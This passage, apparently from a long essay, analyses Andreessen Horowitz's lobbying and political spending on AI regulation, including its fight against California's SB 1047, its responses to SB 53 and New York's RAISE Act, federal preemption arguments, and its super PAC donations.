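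The firm set up a website opposing the bill, and Midha asked the podcast's listeners to phone their assembly members and post on Twitter. AI Political Pulse's *AI policy flame wars* calls the pressure on legislators "astroturf", meaning a fake popular movement. That seems an unfair description of Midha's appeal, which was public and carried the firm's name.

The harshest account is *Lies and deception*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely with the newsletter Transformer. It reports that a16z hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, but does not name the adviser or give the fee. It mainly accuses the firm of repeatedly making false claims about the bill. For instance, Midha had said that developers must "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes. The bill required reasonable assurance, which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical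 certainty". The firm's lawyer quoted that definition six weeks later, while complaining that it was vague.

Lovely is plainly right about this claim. The complaint about the kill switch is less clear-cut, because the July text was badly drafted. The word "lies" also implies that the speakers knew their claims were false, which is harder to establish. Lovely points to an earlier letter, from 2023, in which the firm told President Biden that researchers had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. Martin Casado, an a16z partner, later retracted the claim but left it at the top of his Twitter page. Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* that, after the bill's defeat, Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation.

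Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune in August that the bill's kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Transformer noted that the article did not mention the $100 million Li's new company had raised from investors including a16z. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited Li in opposing the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. Li may well have held this view before taking the money, but readers of the article could not consider whether the investment had influenced her.

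### The other companies

Most of the largest AI companies fought the bill, though they should have wanted it if it was regulatory capture. Meta told lawmakers it would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and Google opposed it too. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reports that OpenAI came out against it in August, saying that the federal government should handle such risks. Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law. The companies' opposition makes Midha's version of the capture theory hard to believe, but it does not refute the theory, because a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its rivals more.

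Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it, and asked for penalties to depend on actual harm. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, posted on X five days later that California should probably pass the bill.

The firm's position on the bill only roughly matched its investments. It sided with OpenAI, in which it held a stake, and with Meta, on whose board Andreessen sat. But it also held a stake in xAI, whose owner was willing to accept the rules. Its defence of open-weight models weakens the theory that it was merely protecting OpenAI, since free models compete with OpenAI's paid ones. The technology writer M.G. Siegler saw this defence as inconsistent with the firm's investments, because neither OpenAI nor xAI was especially open. An investor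 with stakes in both open and closed AI companies could gain from the bill's defeat through either.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models according to their cost and computing power instead of the risks of their use. He said it would have imposed strict standards on a large model's "most basic functions", regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also warned that covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

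Newsom's objections partly matched the firm's. Midha, too, had said that computing power is a poor measure of danger and that lawmakers should regulate uses instead of models. But Newsom did not mention startups, and his objection was nearly the opposite of a16z's on company size. The firm had argued that the bill would reach too many small developers, while Newsom warned that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as the ones it covered. A law that met his objection could have placed duties on small companies that SB 1047 did not cover.

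## Policy positions and political spending since the veto

On 1 November 2024, five weeks after the veto, Andreessen and Horowitz published *AI for Startups*, a joint statement on AI policy with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They write that "Little Tech and Big Tech can work successfully together". They want laws to target people who misuse AI, and governments to regulate only when the benefits outweigh the costs, including the cost of paperwork to startups. They ask regulators to protect open-source models and to let developers choose freely between open and proprietary ones. They argue that copyright law should let machines learn from published works, which they call "the right to learn". They also want the government to release more data and change its purchasing so that more startups can sell to it.

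Small companies would benefit from most of this, but none of it would do Microsoft much harm. The statement contains nothing about acquisitions, the terms on which startups rent computing from Microsoft and its rivals, or large companies favouring their own products. Y Combinator had asked Washington in June for rules on the last of these. On competition, Horowitz and colleagues ask regulators not to "tilt the playing field" towards any one platform, which would restrain governments but not Microsoft. A joint statement contains only what both sides accept, so these gaps don't prove that a16z gave anything up. The firm had not asked for such rules in its own agenda either.

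### What the firm asks for

Since the veto, the firm has mainly argued that governments should regulate the use of AI rather than its development. If someone commits fraud with an AI system, the law should punish the fraud, and if a company's hiring tool discriminates, civil rights law should apply. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* sets out this approach in nine points. Under this plan, Congress would make any rules on how companies build models, and the states would police harmful uses within their borders.

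The plan does include some regulation. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services, and providers would need procedures for users who talk about suicide. A federal office could test whether models help with weapons attacks or can evade human control. Several proposals favour small companies over large ones. The firm wants a public institute that would give startups computing power and data, and an energy policy that does not make them pay for the largest companies' data centres. The plan would also exempt "less powerful models" from a national disclosure rule.

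In its 2025 submission to the White House, a16z wrote that all recent cutting-edge AI products "have come from startups, not Big Tech incumbents". Google's Gemini models are an exception, and the claim is plausible for the other products only if OpenAI counts as a startup.

The table compares the firm's position on six issues with what a small startup and a large AI company would probably want. Those interests are inferred from the companies' costs and revenues, and real companies differ.

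| Issue | Small startup | Large AI company | a16z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to build models | Against | Divided: they cost money but keep rivals out | Against |
| Open-weight models | For: free models to build on | Divided: free models compete with paid ones | For |
| Exemptions by size | For | Against, if it remains covered | For in disclosure rules, but against laws that bind only a few developers |
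| Acquisitions by large companies | For if it hopes to sell, against if it competes with the buyer | For | For |
| Copyright limits on training | Against, if it trains models | Against, but it can afford to pay | Against |
| Federal preemption | For, where state laws cover it | For | For rules on development, but not on use |

The firm wants what most AI startups should want on licences, open-weight models and copyright. A licensing agency would add a fixed cost and an approval requirement, and OpenAI could handle both more easily than a ten-person company. Andreessen attacked the idea of a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies in 2023, a year before the agenda, so the firm did not invent this position for the SB 1047 campaign. Requiring developers to pay for training data would also hurt small ones most.

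Laws with size exemptions are a harder test for the firm. California and New York have both passed one since the veto.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The developer must have used that much computing itself, so a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's large model does not qualify. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A California Assembly committee had earlier proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million.

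Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish a short report with each new model, report serious safety incidents, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies below the computing threshold have no duties as developers under these provisions.

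Of the three hypothetical companies in the SB 1047 example, the legal research startup and the one that fine-tunes a model for $2 million would have no duties. The third, which spends $300 million training its own model, would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

In a statement, Collin McCune of a16z praised "thoughtful provisions" for startups in SB 53 but said that regulating development "risks squeezing out startups" and entrenching the biggest players (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). He also warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" (Fortune, 2025).

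SB 53 seems unlikely to squeeze out startups. The firm's own roadmap would have developers disclose who built a model, when they released it, its intended uses, its languages, its types of input and output, and its terms of use. SB 53 requires nearly the same disclosures from smaller frontier developers. The roadmap omits the published safety plans and risk assessments, which California requires only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Apart from whether a state should make such rules at all, the firm's plan and California's law differ mainly in what they require of the largest developers.

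The firm has a better argument about later changes to the law. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and the legislature wrote that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and could need new legislation. A startup founder has some reason to worry about such changes, though the department can only recommend them.

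OpenAI and Meta were friendlier to the law than a16z. Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased. Anthropic had endorsed it before Newsom signed, although trade groups that include some of these companies asked for a veto. The firm was evidently not only repeating the views of the companies it was closest to. Its supporters could add that large companies accept rules they can afford, but the law's revenue threshold spares the small rivals that such rules would otherwise hurt.

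### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. An earlier State Senate version of the bill covered developers, regardless of revenue, that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, including at least one model that cost more than $5 million.

City & State (2025) reported that the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture firms including a16z, sent legislators a memo against the RAISE Act. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the network also hired lobbyists under contracts worth more than $250,000 and ran advertisements that Google users saw over six million times. Bores said that California venture capital groups had declined to suggest detailed changes to the drafts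 and then spent money to kill the bill.

The American Innovators Network's campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY*, argued that spending toward the $100 million threshold accumulates over a company's whole life, "So every startup will eventually be covered." Treating the threshold as cumulative is a fair reading, since the definition used an aggregate with no time limit, but it is false that every startup would eventually be covered. Only spending on frontier models counted, so a startup that spent $2 million a year training small models would never have reached the threshold. Even if all its training had counted, it would have needed fifty years.

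The largest technology companies were on the same side as a16z. The National Law Review reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta also lobbied on it directly. Y Combinator joined a16z in backing the campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025), so the opposition was not limited to firms with large growth funds.

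Hochul signed the bill in exchange for changes, which were made in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the spending threshold with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

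The new threshold helped companies that train very large models but sell little. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as an example of a company that the original bill would probably have covered. It is a startup by the agenda's definition and one of the ten very valuable private companies in a16z's portfolio. A five-person company building on someone else's model gained nothing from the change, because neither version of the bill covered it.

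### The argument for a federal rule

The best defence of the firm's campaign against state laws is that complying with many of them costs small companies more per employee than large ones. If each state's AI law takes $20,000 of legal work, a company selling in ten states with different laws would pay $200,000, which is $20,000 per employee at a company of ten and $20 at a company of 10,000. Andreessen wrote on X in November 2025 that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer". In a paper on the roles of Congress and the states, a16z says that such patchworks may burden large platforms but can "cripple Little Tech", because a startup has to take engineers off the product to make the changes.

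A month later, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI regulations. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence on government, cites a Bloomberg report that a16z helped shape the order.

The cost argument is sound for laws that cover small companies, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover the ten-person company in the example, so it has no compliance costs under either. The state rules it faces mostly govern how AI is used in areas such as hiring, lending and children's safety, and the firm's roadmap leaves those to the states. Preemption on the firm's terms would therefore remove laws aimed at a handful of large developers and leave in place much of the patchwork of state rules that small companies face.

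The firm answers that rules on development are different because a developer sells the same model everywhere, so one large state "could set the rules for the nation". It also argues that Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce implicitly limits what states may do. These arguments are reasonable grounds for a national rule, which even the sponsors of the RAISE Act told Transformer they would prefer, but the arguments do not show that small companies would save much. The two state laws have also grown more alike, and both let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state approves that standard.

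Founders' own views are harder to establish because the available evidence comes mainly from campaigners. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener listed startup founders among the supporters of SB 53, and Transformer reports that startups and investors backed the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network also has startups as members. Each side can point to founders who agree with it, but these examples don't show what most founders think.

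### Lobbying and election money

Andreessen Horowitz lobbies more than its peers but much less than Big Tech. The American Bazaar reports that partway through 2025 the firm had spent slightly more on federal lobbying than the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade group, which had spent $1.40 million. Sequoia had spent $120,000. Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics.

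By May 2026, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given more in the current election cycle than either George Soros, who gave $102.9 million, or Elon Musk, according to a New York Times count cited by the Latin Times. Much of the firm's political money has gone to crypto and AI.

Andreessen Horowitz has long helped fund Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC. Fairshake claimed to have won 91% of its races in 2024 and took credit for the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that such rates depend on backing candidates who were going to win anyway. In 2026 Fairshake won all 74 of the races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing campaigns, and Brown returned to the Senate.

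Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, applies the same method to AI. It wants light regulation and a national rule that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, which was much of its early money. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that official filings show $50.8 million raised. The committee claimed $125 million for the second half of 2025, but NOTUS says that figure includes affiliated nonprofit groups. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026, bringing their total to $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors.

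The committee's biggest fight was with Bores, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, while Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores lost in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

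Leading the Future's early results had looked better. In March it won all three Republican primaries it had entered in Texas and North Carolina, spending at least $500,000 on each, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Two linked committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

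The committee's choice of Bores as a target is better evidence of whose interests its money served than its election losses are. It spent more opposing Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, than on any general election race, though by the primary the act's main duties applied only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The law therefore mattered little to founders of small companies but a good deal to OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the campaign. A defender could reply that Bores might have written broader rules in Congress, and that Anthropic's money on the other side made the race as much a dispute between large AI companies as an attack on regulation.

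Andreessen also gave $3 million to MAGA Inc., a general pro-Trump super PAC, in spring 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the agenda's promise of efforts "entirely focused on defending Little Tech", unless the promise does not cover personal gifts or supporting Trump in general counts as supporting startups.

### Masnick's charge

Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology site Techdirt, argues in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (29 June 2026) that the firm's founders backed Trump to gain access and power, not for policy reasons. He cites the July 2024 podcast in which they explained their support. They complained that President Biden would not meet them and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen requests, and they described a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club.

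The headline adds that Trump "is shutting down AI". Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that month, after which the company's models went offline. The headline probably refers to this. If so, an administration that the founders had backed as a friend of AI had stopped a leading AI company from operating.

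Masnick is right that the founders cared a lot about being heard, but the podcast does not support the claim that policy was irrelevant. In the same conversation, Horowitz raised a complaint about the treatment of Little Tech, that Biden's White House believed startups would not matter in AI because only a few companies could build large models. Trump also gave the founders policies they had wanted. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office and later moved against state AI laws. The Anthropic episode does show a risk in relying on personal access, since a president who can exempt AI companies from rules can also shut one down, and a small startup is less likely than a16z to get the chance to object over dinner.
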